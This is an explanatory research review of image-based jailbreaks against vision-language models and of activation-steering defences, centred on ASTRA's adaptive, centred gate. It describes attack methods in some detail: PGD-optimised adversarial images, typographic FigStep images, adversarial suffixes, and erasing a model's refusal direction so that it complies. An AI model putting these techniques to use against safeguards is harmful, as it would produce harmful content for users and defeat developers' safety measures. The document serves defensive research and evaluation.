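# Adaptive, input-conditioned steering vectors against image-based jailbreaks

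## What was known by late 2024 about image jailbreaks and activation steering

A vision-language model (VLM) is a language model that takes images as well as text. Developers train VLMs to refuse harmful requests, and a jailbreak is an input that gets a harmful answer anyway. An image-based jailbreak does this with a doctored image. Adaptive steering is a defence that leaves the model's weights unchanged and shifts its activations, the numbers it computes while producing an answer, toward refusal or away from harmful compliance. The size of the shift depends on the input and should be zero for harmless inputs, such as a holiday photograph with a question about the weather.

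Wang, Wang and Zhang (2024), in *Steering Away from Harm*, applied this idea to image attacks with a method called ASTRA. They drew on research into attacks that reach a VLM through its images and on steering experiments, most of them on text-only models.

### How an image reaches the language model

*FigStep* (Gong, Ran and colleagues, 2023) describes the three parts of a VLM. An image encoder turns the picture into vectors. A connector, which in some models is a single trained layer, maps those vectors into the space the language model uses to represent words. The language model then processes these visual tokens and the text as one sequence and generates its answer. MiniGPT-4, an open model from 2023 that researchers have used to test many of these attacks, represents a 224 by 224 pixel image as 32 visual tokens.

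Developers of vision-language models (VLMs) usually take a language model that someone else has already trained to refuse harmful text, then attach a vision encoder. MiniGPT-4's developers trained only the connector between the two, and most popular open VLMs of that time were released without a rigorous safety assessment of the combined system. The refusal training therefore covered harmful requests in text, and it was an open question whether it also covered the same requests arriving as visual tokens.

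Gong and colleagues gave models benign and prohibited questions, once as text and once as pictures of text, and plotted the vectors from the language model's last layer in two dimensions. In MiniGPT-4 and LLaVA, another open VLM, the two kinds of question formed separate clusters when given as text but overlapped when given as pictures, even though the models could read the pictures. A third model, CogVLM, did not separate the questions in either format, so the loss of separation does not explain image jailbreaks in every model design.

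Images also give an attacker far more possible inputs than text does. In *Visual Adversarial Examples Jailbreak Aligned Large Language Models*, Qi, Henderson and colleagues (2023) compared a MiniGPT-4 image, which takes up 32 tokens, with 32 tokens of text. A vocabulary of 10,000 words allows about $10^{128}$ such texts, while the pixels allow about $10^{362507}$ images. Pixel values also vary almost continuously, so an attacker with the model's weights can calculate which way to adjust each one, whereas words can only be swapped for other words and the results tested.

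### Two families of attack

Researchers sort image jailbreaks into perturbation-based attacks, which optimise an image's pixels until the image elicits harmful output, and structured attacks, which show the harmful request in the image as legible text or a picture.

Qi and colleagues supplied the standard example of a perturbation-based attack. They started from a photograph of a panda and adjusted it to make the model more likely to produce a set of 66 hateful sentences. The perturbation radius, ε, is the most that any colour value in any pixel may change from the original. Colour values run from 0 to 255, so ε = 16/255 allows a shift of at most 16 steps. This limit is written $\|x_{adv} - x\|_\infty \le \varepsilon$, where $x$ is the original image and $x_{adv}$ is the adjusted one. In the unconstrained version, the attacker starts from random noise and may use any pixel values.

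They then paired the finished image with 40 harmful requests and checked MiniGPT-4's answers by hand. Requests for attacks on particular groups of people succeeded 26.2% of the time with the untouched panda, 61.5% at ε = 16/255 and 78.5% with no limit. For violence and crime, the rate rose from 50.1% to 80.0% at the smallest radius. None of the 66 sentences concerned arson or murder, so the image had weakened the model's restraint in general and had not just made it repeat some phrases. MiniGPT-4 was also poorly defended to begin with, since it helped with half of the violence and crime requests even without an attack.

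A LLaVA model built on Llama-2-Chat, a language model with much stronger safety training, is harder to attack. Without an attack, 9.2% of its continuations of provocative prompts counted as toxic. An image optimised on the model itself raised this to 52.3%, while images optimised on other models raised it to at most 20.6%. Safety training on text gave little protection against attackers who had the model's weights and somewhat more against those who didn't.

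Structured attacks require neither access to the model's weights nor optimisation. FigStep turns the forbidden request into a picture of text and adds a written instruction that looks innocent by itself. Gong and colleagues tried it on six open VLMs with 500 harmful questions and measured the attack success rate (ASR), the share of attempts that a judge rates as producing harmful output. The average ASR rose from 44.8% for plain text questions to 82.5% with FigStep. On the MiniGPT-4 variant built on Llama-2-Chat, it rose from 23.8% to 82.6%.

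Their best evidence that the image itself matters is a 50-question control in which they gave the models the same words entirely as text. LLaVA complied with 60% of the questions, MiniGPT-4 with 30% and CogVLM with none. When they moved the harmful part into the image, the rates rose to 92%, 90% and 82%.

*MM-SafetyBench* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) is a larger test of the same weakness, with 1,680 questions across 13 scenarios. Each question is paired with three images, for 5,040 pairs. One image is a generated picture of the question's key phrase, one shows the phrase as written text, and one combines both. On the smaller LLaVA-1.5, the average ASR was 41.0% with no image, 45.4% with the generated picture, 71.5% with the written phrase and 72.1% with both. The written phrase accounted for nearly all of the increase, and in some scenarios the generated picture lowered the ASR.

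These averages understate the effect on clearly harmful requests, because they include five scenarios, on topics such as legal advice and political lobbying, where LLaVA already answered at least 79% of the text questions. In the scenario on illegal activity, ASR rose from 5.3% to 79.4%. Liu and colleagues suggest that a relevant image activates the parts of the model that link vision to language, which developers had trained on data without any safety content.

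The specific models in these studies are now dated. Zeng, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *SafeSteer*, ran FigStep on 40 illegal-activity questions, and it succeeded on 97.5% of them against LLaVA-1.5 and 30% against the newer Qwen2.5-VL. UMK, another attack they tested, succeeded on all 40 questions against Qwen2.5-VL. Shi, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *MME-Safety*, tested 17 recent multimodal models and again report that combinations of image and text easily bypass safeguards designed for only one of them.

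### Steering vectors

While a model runs, it holds a vector of numbers for each token at each of its layers. This vector is the activation, written $h$. In the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 there are 32 layers and each activation has 4,096 entries. Steering means adding something to $h$ during the run, and the usual way to find out what to add is to subtract one average from another:

$$r = \frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{x \in A} h(x) \;-\; \frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{x \in B} h(x)$$

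Here $A$ is a set of harmful prompts, $B$ is a set of harmless ones, and $h(x)$ is the activation at a chosen layer and token. Whatever the two sets have in common cancels out, and $r$ points from harmless to harmful.

Suppose activations had only two entries. Two harmless prompts give (4, 1) and (6, 1), with mean (5, 1). Two harmful prompts give (7, 5) and (9, 5), with mean (8, 5). The steering vector $r$ = (3, 4) is the difference between the means, so adding it to the harmless mean gives the harmful mean. It has length 5, and the unit vector in the same direction is $\hat r$ = (0.6, 0.8).

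Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) showed in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* that, in models that refuse harmful requests, that shift produces a refusal. They studied 13 open, text-only chat models of 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. For each model, they used 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions to compute a candidate $r$ at every layer and at each of the formatting tokens that follow the user's text. They then kept the candidate that worked best on a separate validation set.

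They then erased the component of every activation along $\hat r$, replacing $h$ with $h - \hat r \hat r^{\top} h$ at all layers and tokens, and gave the models 100 harmful instructions. Models that had refused nearly all of them now largely complied. Next they added $r$ at a single layer and gave the models 100 harmless instructions, which the models refused. When asked for three benefits of yoga, the 7-billion-parameter Gemma declined, saying yoga "can be dangerous and potentially harmful".

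The result is causal, so it is stronger evidence than a pattern in a plot. Still, Arditi and colleagues call it an existence proof and leave open what the direction represents. It might represent refusal itself, or the harm or danger that leads the model to refuse.

Later work complicated the idea that a single direction controls refusal. According to the review in *Minionese* (2026), Wollschläger and colleagues found cones of directions that can each cause refusal, and Zhao and colleagues separated a harmfulness direction from a refusal direction. A model can still represent a request as harmful after a jailbreak has suppressed its refusal. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compares 11 categories of refusal and finds a distinct direction for each. However, steering along any of them produces much the same trade-off between more refusals and more unwarranted refusals,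 so a single direction remains a workable approximation for a defender.

*AlphaSteer* (2025) and *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) still use this subtraction, but they sort the prompts by whether the model refused rather than by whether the content was harmful.

### Why a fixed push fails

The obvious defence is to add the refusal direction all the time:

$$h' = h + \alpha r$$

where α sets the strength. What Arditi and colleagues offered as proof of causation is then a side effect, because the yoga question gets the same push as everything else. Tuning α does not cure this. The push moves every activation by the same vector, so the distance between any two of them stays what it was.

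A middle value of α could make the model refuse plain harmful requests and still answer harmless ones, because plain harmful requests start out closer to refusal. Jailbreaks are harder to separate from harmless requests. Arditi and colleagues took one adversarial suffix, a string of odd text that makes a model comply, and appended it to 128 harmful instructions. The component along the refusal direction dropped to about the level of harmless prompts, but a random suffix of the same length did not have this effect. They tested only one suffix on one small model. If the pattern is general, a successful jailbreak lies among the harmless inputs, say at (6, 2) in the example above, and any push that makes the model refuse it also makes the model refuse the harmless input at (6, 1).

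In *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering*, Lee, Padhi and colleagues (2024) measured how steering changed refusals in seven text models, using 450 harmful and 500 harmless prompts. The table gives the percentage of prompts each model refused with no steering, with fixed steering, and with gated steering, where a rule decides from the prompt whether to steer.

| Model | Harmful, none | Harmful, fixed | Harmful, gated | Harmless, none | Harmless, fixed | Harmless, gated |
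|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5 1.8B | 45.8 | 100.0 | 90.7 | 0.0 | 96.4 | 2.2 |
| Danube 3 | 46.2 | 77.1 | 69.8 | 0.6 | 46.0 | 1.8 |
| OLMo SFT | 53.1 | 93.3 | 86.2 | 5.2 | 89.6 | 6.0 |
| Zephyr Beta | 35.8 | 99.3 | 88.2 | 0.2 | 94.8 | 6.8 |
| Hermes 2 Pro | 19.3 | 98.0 | 83.3 | 1.0 | 91.8 | 2.4 |
| Qwen 1.5 32B | 80.7 | 84.4 | 86.7 | 3.0 | 80.6 | 3.2 |
| NeuralDaredevil | 25.8 | 99.1 | 83.3 | 2.4 | 98.6 | 3.0 |

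Fixed steering did worst on the larger Qwen model, where it raised the refusal rate by under 4 points on harmful prompts and by nearly 78 points on harmless ones.

### The first gates

*InferAligner* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) used an earlier gate. It projects the activation $h$ of the prompt's last token onto a difference-of-means vector $s$ and adds a bias $b$, set to minus the average projection of the training prompts. If $h^{\top}s + b > 0$, the gate is 1 and the model gets the push; otherwise the gate is 0 and the model runs unchanged. In the two-dimensional example, with $s = \hat r$, the harmless prompts project to 3.2 and 4.4 and the harmful ones to 8.2 and 9.4. The average is 6.3, so the gate opens only for the two harmful prompts.

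InferAligner takes its gate vector from the protected model, which may have had no safety training, and its push vector from a related safety-trained model, such as Llama-2-Chat for models built on Llama 2. When Wang and colleagues took the push vector from the protected model instead, it did little to lower ASR. Apparently, a model without safety training can distinguish harmful requests without having learned to refuse them.

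On a Llama 2 model fine-tuned for finance, the method cut ASR from 38.4% to 0% on plain harmful instructions and from 48.2% to 0.2% on a set of text jailbreaks, with accuracy on financial tasks unchanged at 92.9%. Those tasks are so plainly harmless that they hardly test the gate for false alarms. The same team also applied vectors from Llama-2-Chat to LLaVA-1.5, which then refused all 100 requests in a new benchmark that requires image and text together, early evidence that a direction found in text can steer a VLM. However, the benchmark consists of harmful questions about pictures and contains no images optimised to break the model.

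Conditional activation steering, or CAST, is the method behind the gated columns in the table. Lee and colleagues keep two vectors: a behaviour vector $v$ that induces refusal and a condition vector $c$ that marks a class of prompts. The update is

$$h' = h + f\big(\mathrm{sim}(h, \mathrm{proj}_c h)\big)\,\alpha\, v$$

Here $\mathrm{proj}_c h$ is the part of $h$ that lies along $c$, and sim is the cosine between $h$ and that projection. This equals the absolute cosine between $h$ and $c$, though in practice the method first passes the projection through a tanh function. The function $f$ returns 1 or 0 depending on which side of a threshold θ the similarity falls. The method performs this check once, while the model processes the prompt, and if the condition holds, it adds $\alpha v$ at every later step of the answer.

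The method centres the activations of both sets of prompts and takes the direction of greatest variation, rather than the difference between their means. A search over the training data then picks the layer, the threshold and whether steering triggers above or below that threshold. For Hermes 2 Pro, it chose layer 7 and a similarity below 0.048. Useful thresholds for that model lay between 0 and 0.1, whereas those for Zephyr's harmfulness condition lay between 0.4 and 0.6, so settings do not transfer from one model to another.

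The gate removed almost all of the harm to ordinary use, but it lowered refusal of harmful prompts by 7 to 16 points in six of the seven models. These results support only limited conclusions, because the harmful training prompts were machine-written variations on prompts from the benchmark that also supplied the test, and none of the test prompts was a jailbreak. A gate should work less well on jailbreaks. In the example, the point (6, 2) projects to 5.2, below the cut-off of 6.3, so the simple gate would leave it unsteered. A gate that detects harmfulness may work better than one that detects refusal, if the two are separate inside the model.

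### Measures and threat models

Papers measure attack success rate (ASR) in different ways. Gong and colleagues read the answers themselves and counted an attack on a question as successful if any of five attempts worked. This gave an ASR of 90% on MiniGPT-4 and 82% on CogVLM, compared with around 60% on each with a single attempt. Wang and colleagues used GPT-3.5 to judge the answers of their text models. On 120 hand-labelled cases, GPT-3.5 agreed with the human labels 98.2% of the time, while the best of three other methods, including matching stock refusal phrases, agreed 78.3% of the time. Rates from different papers are therefore comparable only where the judge and the number of attempts are the same.

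Toxicity scores measure how offensive the output is, whether or not it helps anyone do harm. A classifier such as Detoxify scores each text from 0 to 1. Qi and colleagues report the share of outputs that score above 0.5, while Wang, Wang and Zhang report the average score, so two percentages with the same name may measure different things.

Attacks also differ in what the attacker knows and what the defender has seen. A known attack is of a kind the defender used to build or tune the defence. An unseen attack is of a different kind, such as a picture of written text when the defence was built from optimised images. In both cases the attacker ignores the defence, whereas an adaptive attack is designed with knowledge of the defence or feedback from it.

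Qi and colleagues tested a defence that adds noise to the incoming image and then uses a diffusion model to restore it. Against attacks at ε = 16/255, the defence with a moderate amount of noise cut the share of toxic outputs from 53.6% to 37.5%, close to the 34.8% for an unattacked image. They warned that an adaptive attack might still get through. In the strictest adaptive test, which Wang, Wang and Zhang ran on ASTRA, the attacker has the model's weights and every component of the defence, and optimises the image against the defended model. If the defence uses a gate, the attacker must search for an image that draws out a harmful answer without opening the gate.

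## How ASTRA builds and applies a harm direction (November 2024)

ASTRA subtracts a harm direction, a steering vector that points toward harmful compliance, from a VLM's activations as the model generates its answer. Wang and colleagues at the University of Illinois released it in November 2024 and presented it at CVPR, a computer vision conference, in June 2025. The defender finds the direction in advance, and a gate then sets how much of it to subtract at each new token.

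Earlier steering methods, such as InferAligner, took their directions from text. Wang and colleagues found that text-derived directions protected less well against optimised images, which they attribute to a mismatch between the vectors that text and images produce. ASTRA therefore takes its direction from attack images.

### Making the attack images

The defender starts with 16 ordinary photographs from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled pictures, and turns each into a jailbreak with projected gradient descent (PGD). This is a standard way to optimise an image against a model whose weights the attacker has. Each step is

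$$x \leftarrow \Pi_\varepsilon\big(x - \eta\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(x))\big)$$

The loss $L$ is low when the model gives the target text a high probability. The gradient $\nabla_x L$ measures how the loss changes with each colour value in the image $x$, and each step moves every value by the step size η in the direction that lowers the loss. The operator $\Pi_\varepsilon$ then keeps each value within ε of its value in the original photograph. Wang and colleagues ran 2,500 steps per image. They set η to 1/255 on MiniGPT-4 and to a quarter of that on Qwen2-VL and LLaVA-1.5, the other two models they defended.

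ASTRA uses two kinds of attack image. The toxicity images raise the probability of the 66 hateful sentences that Qi and colleagues had used. The jailbreak images raise the probability that the model will reply affirmatively to harmful instructions from two public collections, AdvBench and Anthropic-HHH. Both kinds were made at four strengths, with ε set to 16/255, 32/255, 64/255 or no limit. Each combination has its own set of images and its own steering vector, so the main results involve eight vectors for each model.

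### Image attribution

Wang and colleagues assume that some parts of an attack image do more of the work than others. Image attribution is their procedure for finding those parts. It masks random subsets of the visual tokens and measures how each masking changes the probability that the model will comply with a harmful instruction:

$$f(g) = \log P\big(r \mid \mathrm{Ablate}(x_v, g),\, x_t\big)$$

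Here $x_v$ stands for the image's visual tokens, $x_t$ for the harmful instruction, and $r$ for a response opening of the form "Sure, …". The vector $g$ has one entry for each visual token, which is 1 if the procedure keeps the token and 0 if it masks it. The logarithm turns a product of token probabilities into a sum, which suits a model that adds up the tokens' contributions.

After 96 random maskings, the defender fits such a model, called a linear surrogate:

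$$\hat f(g) = b + \sum_j w_j\, g_j$$

The weight $w_j$ estimates how much the presence of token $j$ adds to the log probability of compliance. The fitting method is Lasso, which chooses the weights that minimise

$$\sum_i \big(f(g_i) - \hat f(g_i)\big)^2 + \lambda \sum_j |w_j|$$

The second term penalises large weights, and it sets the weights of unimportant tokens to exactly zero.

Suppose an image had only three visual tokens and, with all three present, the log probability of "Sure" was −2, a probability of about 14%. Masking the first token lowers it to −6, or about 0.2%. Masking the second lowers it to −2.1, and masking the third lowers it to −3. If the effects add up, the weights are 4, 0.1 and 1. Lasso would shrink all three a little and probably set the second to zero, and the first token would rank first.

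The Lasso penalty matters more for LLaVA-1.5 than for MiniGPT-4. MiniGPT-4 has only 32 visual tokens, so 96 measurements are plenty. LLaVA-1.5 has 576, so without the penalty, infinitely many sets of weights would fit its 96 measurements perfectly. Lasso can still find a sensible answer if only a few tokens matter, but that assumption could be wrong because PGD alters pixels all over the image.

The score also measures compliance only by the first words of a reply. A model can begin with "Sure" and then say something harmless, or give harmful help without that opening. Wang and colleagues ran the attribution three times on each image, with different harmful instructions, to keep the scores from depending on a single request.

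Attribution takes little computing because the surrogate needs only forward passes through the model. They describe the whole preparation as light on computing for this reason, but it also requires adversarial images, which take far longer to make. Park, Seo and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Misses Visual Risk*, timed the full procedure on the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5 while comparing it with their own defence. Making the images with PGD took 469 minutes, or 99% of the total, while attribution took 2.6 minutes and collecting activations took less than one. The procedure still fits into a single night, but a defender who wants vectors for several attack strengths has to make a new set of images for each.

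### From masked images to a steering vector

The defender now masks the 15 highest-scoring tokens in each attack image and compares the model's activations with and without them:

$$v = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x_v \in D} \Big[a\big(x_v, x_{\text{template}}\big) - a\big(\mathrm{Mask}(x_v), x_{\text{template}}\big)\Big]$$

$D$ is the set of 16 images. $a$ is the activation of the last input token at a chosen layer (layer 14 in the 7-billion-parameter model and layer 20 in the two 13-billion-parameter models). The text input $x_{\text{template}}$ contains only the formatting that normally surrounds a user's message.

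This is a difference of averages, like the refusal direction that Arditi and colleagues computed, but the inputs it compares are much more similar. Arditi and colleagues used harmful and harmless prompts about different things, whereas ASTRA compares each image with a partly masked copy of itself, without a harmful request in either case. Wang and colleagues left the query empty so that the vector would not depend on the wording of particular requests and would also work against other jailbreaks.

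The subtraction doesn't isolate harm perfectly. The 15 masked tokens also carry ordinary picture content, such as part of an animal's head, so the difference includes that too. Averaging over 16 photographs of different subjects should cancel most of it. As Wang and colleagues added images, the defence on LLaVA-1.5 improved quickly and then levelled off, which fits this explanation. PGD also altered the tokens that stay visible, so the masked copy remains partly adversarial. The vector therefore represents only what the strongest tokens add to the rest of the attack.

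Fifteen tokens cover nearly half of the image in MiniGPT-4 but less than 3% in LLaVA-1.5. The contrast used to compute $v$ is therefore quite different in the two models, although the formula is the same.

To check that the vector $v$ affects harmful output, Wang and colleagues moved MiniGPT-4's activations both ways along it, by 0.8 times the activation's length. At suitable middle and late layers, they could shift the model's output in either direction. Arditi and colleagues gave the same kind of causal evidence for refusal. This evidence shows that $v$ controls something related to toxicity in that model, though not that it represents harm in general.

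### From a fixed push to a gate

The simplest way to use the vector is to subtract it everywhere. With $\hat v = v/\|v\|$ for the unit vector, the update is

$$h' = h - \alpha\,\hat v$$

Because a fixed push also shifts harmless inputs, Wang and colleagues replace the fixed amount with one that depends on the angle between the activation and the harm direction:

$$h' = h - \alpha\,\max\big(\cos(h, v),\, 0\big)\,\hat v \qquad\text{where}\qquad \cos(h,v) = \frac{h^{\top}v}{\|h\|\,\|v\|}$$

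The cosine is 1 when $h$ points the same way as $v$, 0 when the two are perpendicular and negative when they are more than 90 degrees apart. Taking the maximum with 0 turns negative values into 0, so the formula doesn't change an activation that points away from the harm direction. Without this step, a negative cosine would reverse the steering and push the activation toward the harm direction.

This version fails if activations cluster far from the origin, as Wang and colleagues observed that they may. Suppose again that activations have two entries and that ordinary ones gather around $h_0$ = (8, 6). Let the harm direction be $v$ = (0, 1), so that only the second entry concerns harm. A benign activation $h$ = (9, 6) differs from the centre only in the first entry, while an adversarial one, $h$ = (8, 8), differs only in the second. Their cosines with $v$ are

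$$\frac{6}{\sqrt{9^2+6^2}} \approx 0.555 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{8}{\sqrt{8^2+8^2}} \approx 0.707$$

The benign input has not moved in the harmful direction, but it gets 78% as much steering as the attack. Raising α would strengthen the steering on both inputs without changing that ratio.

The general reason is visible if one writes an activation as the centre plus a displacement, $h = h_0 + d$. Then

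$$\cos(h, v) = \frac{h_0^{\top}v + d^{\top}v}{\|h\|\,\|v\|}$$

Only $d$ carries information about the particular input. If the cluster lies far from the origin compared with its width, $h_0^{\top}v$, which is the same for every input, can easily be much larger in magnitude than $d^{\top}v$. The gate is then open for nearly every input if $h_0^{\top}v$ is positive, and may never open if it is negative. With a centre at (8, −6), an attack displaced by the same two units would lie at (8, −4) and have a cosine of −0.447, so the formula would not steer it.

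### Centring

The remedy is to measure the angle from the centre of the cluster, a step that Wang and colleagues call calibration. ASTRA's final update is

$$h' = h - \alpha\,\max\big(\cos(h - h_0,\, v)\,\|h\|,\; 0\big)\,\hat v$$

In the example, the benign activation has $h - h_0$ = (1, 0), which is perpendicular to $v$, so its centred cosine is 0 and the gate now shuts completely. The adversarial activation has $h - h_0$ = (0, 2), which is parallel to $v$, so its centred cosine is 1 and the gate opens completely. The steering vector needs no centring because it is already a difference between activations.

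The centre $h_0$ comes from very little data. The main text of the paper describes it as an average over queries from a large amount of test data, but in the supplement Wang and colleagues specify 21 ImageNet images, each with the question "What is the image about?". They average the activations of all the tokens the model generates in its answers. The average therefore covers many more than 21 vectors, but they all come from short descriptions of photographs. A request to read a chart or solve a geometry problem could produce activations some way from that centre. Whether the gate then opens depends on the direction in which they differ from $h_0$, and the way $h_0$ is built doesn't guarantee that the gate stays closed.

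ASTRA applies the update only to newly generated tokens and recalculates the gate for each one, whereas CAST determines once per prompt whether to steer. ASTRA's gate can therefore open partway through an answer that starts out harmless and then turns harmful. Taken literally, steering only new tokens leaves the first token of the answer unsteered, because the model predicts it from the last token of the input.

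### How hard the gate pushes

ASTRA's gate begins to open as soon as the centred cosine rises above zero, whereas the gates of InferAligner and CAST use a threshold. If harmless activations were scattered evenly around $h_0$, half of them would have a positive cosine and be steered to some extent. ASTRA relies on most of those cosines being small.

How small they need to be depends on α, because the final formula multiplies the push by the length of the activation. Wang and colleagues chose α on a validation set to balance defence against usefulness, and they settled on 5 or 7 for MiniGPT-4, 7 for Qwen2-VL, and 10 or 15 for LLaVA-1.5. The size of the shift relative to the activation is

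$$\frac{\|h' - h\|}{\|h\|} = \alpha\,\max\big(\cos(h-h_0,v),\,0\big)$$

At these settings, a centred cosine of only 0.1 shifts $h$ by a large amount, 0.5 to 1.5 times its own length. In the two-way test on MiniGPT-4, a shift of 0.8 times the length of $h$ was enough to change what the model wrote. With α = 7, the gate produces a shift of that size at a cosine of 0.11.

In a space of thousands of dimensions, however, two random directions are almost always close to perpendicular. For activations with 4,096 entries, the typical cosine between them is about 0.016, so α = 7 shifts the activation by about a tenth of its length. This is only a rough guide because real activations are not random, but it shows why the same α can change the activations of most harmless inputs only a little while greatly changing an activation that points even slightly toward $v$.

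Wang and colleagues describe the step as removing the harmful component. At the strengths they use, it does considerably more. Write $c$ for the centred cosine, when it is positive. Before steering, the activation's displacement from the centre along $\hat v$ is $c\,\|h-h_0\|$. Afterwards it is

$$c\,\big(\|h-h_0\| - \alpha\|h\|\big)$$

Setting α = $\|h-h_0\|/\|h\|$ would remove the component exactly, and any larger value moves the activation to the opposite side of the centre. In the example, the adversarial activation (8, 8) has a length of 11.3 and lies 2 units from the centre, so α = 0.18 would bring it back to (8, 6). With α = 5, ASTRA moves it to (8, −48.6), well past the centre. The example exaggerates the effect, since a real attack is unlikely to have a centred cosine of 1. But when the cluster is far from the origin, $\|h-h_0\|$ is smaller than $\|h\|$, so every α above 1 reverses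 the component.

Because the gate uses an angle, it also ignores distance from the centre. An activation at (8, 6.1) is only a twentieth as far from the centre as the attack at (8, 8), but it lies in the same direction, so its centred cosine is also 1 and it gets nearly the same push. A gate based on the length of the projection, such as InferAligner's, would treat these two activations differently. With thousands of dimensions, a harmless input will rarely differ from the centre only along $v$, and its differences in other directions normally keep its cosine low.

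The shift ASTRA applies varies with every token, although the defender sets α once for a model and kind of attack. Park and colleagues, introducing their own later adaptive defence, describe ASTRA as steering with a fixed strength, which is true only of α. Zeng and colleagues make a similar complaint about earlier activation methods, including ASTRA.

### What each component contributes

Wang and colleagues tested the two main ideas, attribution and centring, on Qwen2-VL by removing one or both. Without attribution, they computed the vector from the difference between the entire attack image and an empty one. They also tried a random noise vector. The table compares these variants with the undefended model. It shows ASR in percent at each attack strength for the jailbreak images, and the average toxicity score, in percent, over the same four strengths for the toxicity images.

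| Steering vector | Centred | ASR, 16/255 | ASR, 32/255 | ASR, 64/255 | ASR, no limit | Mean toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 67.3 | 70.5 | 71.8 | 76.4 | 52.8 |
| Random noise | Yes | 64.6 | 67.3 | 69.1 | 76.4 | 53.5 |
| Whole image | No | 60.9 | 44.6 | 63.6 | 75.5 | 41.5 |
| Attributed tokens | No | 50.0 | 24.6 | 51.8 | 72.7 | 31.7 |
| Whole image | Yes | 46.8 | 47.3 | 42.7 | 22.7 | 25.0 |
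| Attributed tokens | Yes | 6.1 | 5.0 | 18.2 | 15.5 | 5.9 |

Starting from the uncentred whole-image vector, attribution alone lowers the average ASR by 11 points and centring alone by 21. Together they lower it by 50, more than the sum of their separate effects. This makes sense if the gate and the push both depend on $v$. The more precise direction from attribution is of limited use if the gate measures the wrong angle. Centring corrects the angle, but the gate still responds to irrelevant features if the direction is imprecise.

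Attribution helps most against faint attacks. With centring in place, it lowers ASR from 46.8% to 6.1% at ε = 16/255, but only from 22.7% to 15.5% when the perturbation is unlimited. A faint perturbation leaves the photograph intact, so the difference between the whole image and an empty one is probably mostly ordinary picture content. If an unlimited perturbation overwrites much of the photograph, the whole image represents the attack reasonably well.

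Results without centring are less consistent. With no limit on the perturbation, using attributed tokens without centring reduced ASR only from 76.4% to 72.7%, but on toxicity images of the same strength it cut the average score from 53.4% to 10.5%. The two tests use different steering vectors, and an uncentred gate depends heavily on the angle between the vector and $h_0$. The gate could have been mostly open for one vector and mostly shut for the other, which would explain the difference, but the published results don't include the cosines needed to confirm this.

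The comparison is weaker evidence for centring than it appears, because the clipped-cosine formula and the final one differ in the factor $\|h\|$ as well as in the centre. If the uncentred runs dropped that factor and kept the same α, their steering was much weaker, and part of the apparent benefit of centring comes from stronger steering. Wang and colleagues describe the test as adding or omitting the centre in the projection, which suggests that they kept the factor, but they don't give the formula or the α they used in those rows.

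The random-noise control is also weak. A random vector is nearly perpendicular to almost every activation, so the gate adds very little of it and the model runs almost unchanged. The result therefore can't rule out that an equally large push in an arbitrary direction would also stop the attack. A stricter control would apply the random vector with the same strength that ASTRA uses on each token. The whole-image rows are better evidence that the choice of direction matters, because that vector also comes from the attack images and has an effect.

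The jailbreak test set had 110 prompts, so a single prompt changes the result by 0.9 points and the difference between 6.1% and 5.0% is not meaningful. The larger gaps are well beyond this noise, but they come from one model and from attack images of the same kind and strength as those used to build the vector.

### Fixed against adaptive steering

Wang and colleagues compared the final, adaptive formula with fixed steering on MiniGPT-4 and Qwen2-VL. They varied α for both methods and measured toxicity under attack images with ε = 16/255, as well as performance on MM-Vet, a benchmark of open-ended questions about ordinary pictures. Both methods reduced toxicity, but fixed steering lowered MM-Vet scores much more, enough that they considered it impractical.

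In the fixed formula, α is the length of the shift, while in the adaptive one it multiplies the activation's own length, so equal values don't mean equal strength. The methods therefore need to be compared across their ranges of α, and on these two models the adaptive one offered better combinations of safety and usefulness. The test covered only toxicity and only the weakest of the four attack strengths.

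The gate reduces the trade-off but doesn't eliminate it. When Park and colleagues tuned ASTRA for other models, they too found that a larger α lowered ASR but worsened performance on harmless tasks. This is as expected of a gate with no threshold, because raising α also enlarges every small, unwanted push. They also found that the best layer varied among models of about 7 billion parameters, so the original choice of layer 14 for that size isn't a general rule.

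### Ordinary use and speed

Wang and colleagues found that ASTRA lowered performance on ordinary tasks most on MM-Vet, where LLaVA-1.5 fell from 32.6 to 30.6 points. Scores changed by less than a point on MMBench, a multiple-choice test, and on XSTest, a set of harmless requests that sound risky. ASTRA added at most about 0.6 milliseconds per token on each of the three models, taking Qwen2-VL from 27.4 to 28.0 milliseconds. JailGuard, a defence that generates nine responses and compares them, took 245 milliseconds per token.

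A gate can harm ordinary use without causing unnecessary refusals, and with ASTRA, refusals may not be the most likely problem. The method subtracts a harm direction and adds no refusal direction, so a steered model doesn't necessarily refuse. In the published examples, Qwen2-VL declined to explain how to obtain illegal drugs, but LLaVA-1.5 described a lizard on a branch when asked for a plan to manipulate stock prices, and MiniGPT-4 said the image wasn't showing up when asked for a computer virus. The last two answers are harmless, but they give the user no sign that a safety measure has intervened.

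If the gate opened by mistake on a harmless request, the model might give a similarly irrelevant answer. XSTest would probably not detect this, since Wang and colleagues scored compliance by matching strings in the reply, and an irrelevant description contains none of the usual refusal phrases. Their MM-Vet test, which used 100 questions, is better at detecting the problem because a judge model grades the content of each answer.

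The team checked whether defended answers to attacks were still coherent by measuring their perplexity, which is higher when text is less predictable to a language model. On the jailbreak images, perplexity rose from 3.7 to 8.6 for LLaVA-1.5 and by smaller amounts for the other two models. The team considers these values reasonable. On the toxicity images, perplexity fell for all three models.

Park and colleagues found larger losses on some other models. The table gives each model's MM-Vet score before and after they added ASTRA, and the layer and α they chose for it.

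| Model | Layer | α | MM-Vet, undefended | MM-Vet, ASTRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 20 | 5 | 30.5 | 29.0 |
| InternLM-XComposer-2.5 | 20 | 10 | 50.1 | 47.8 |
| Qwen-VL-Chat | 12 | 50 | 48.7 | 40.1 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 12 | 50 | 52.8 | 37.1 |

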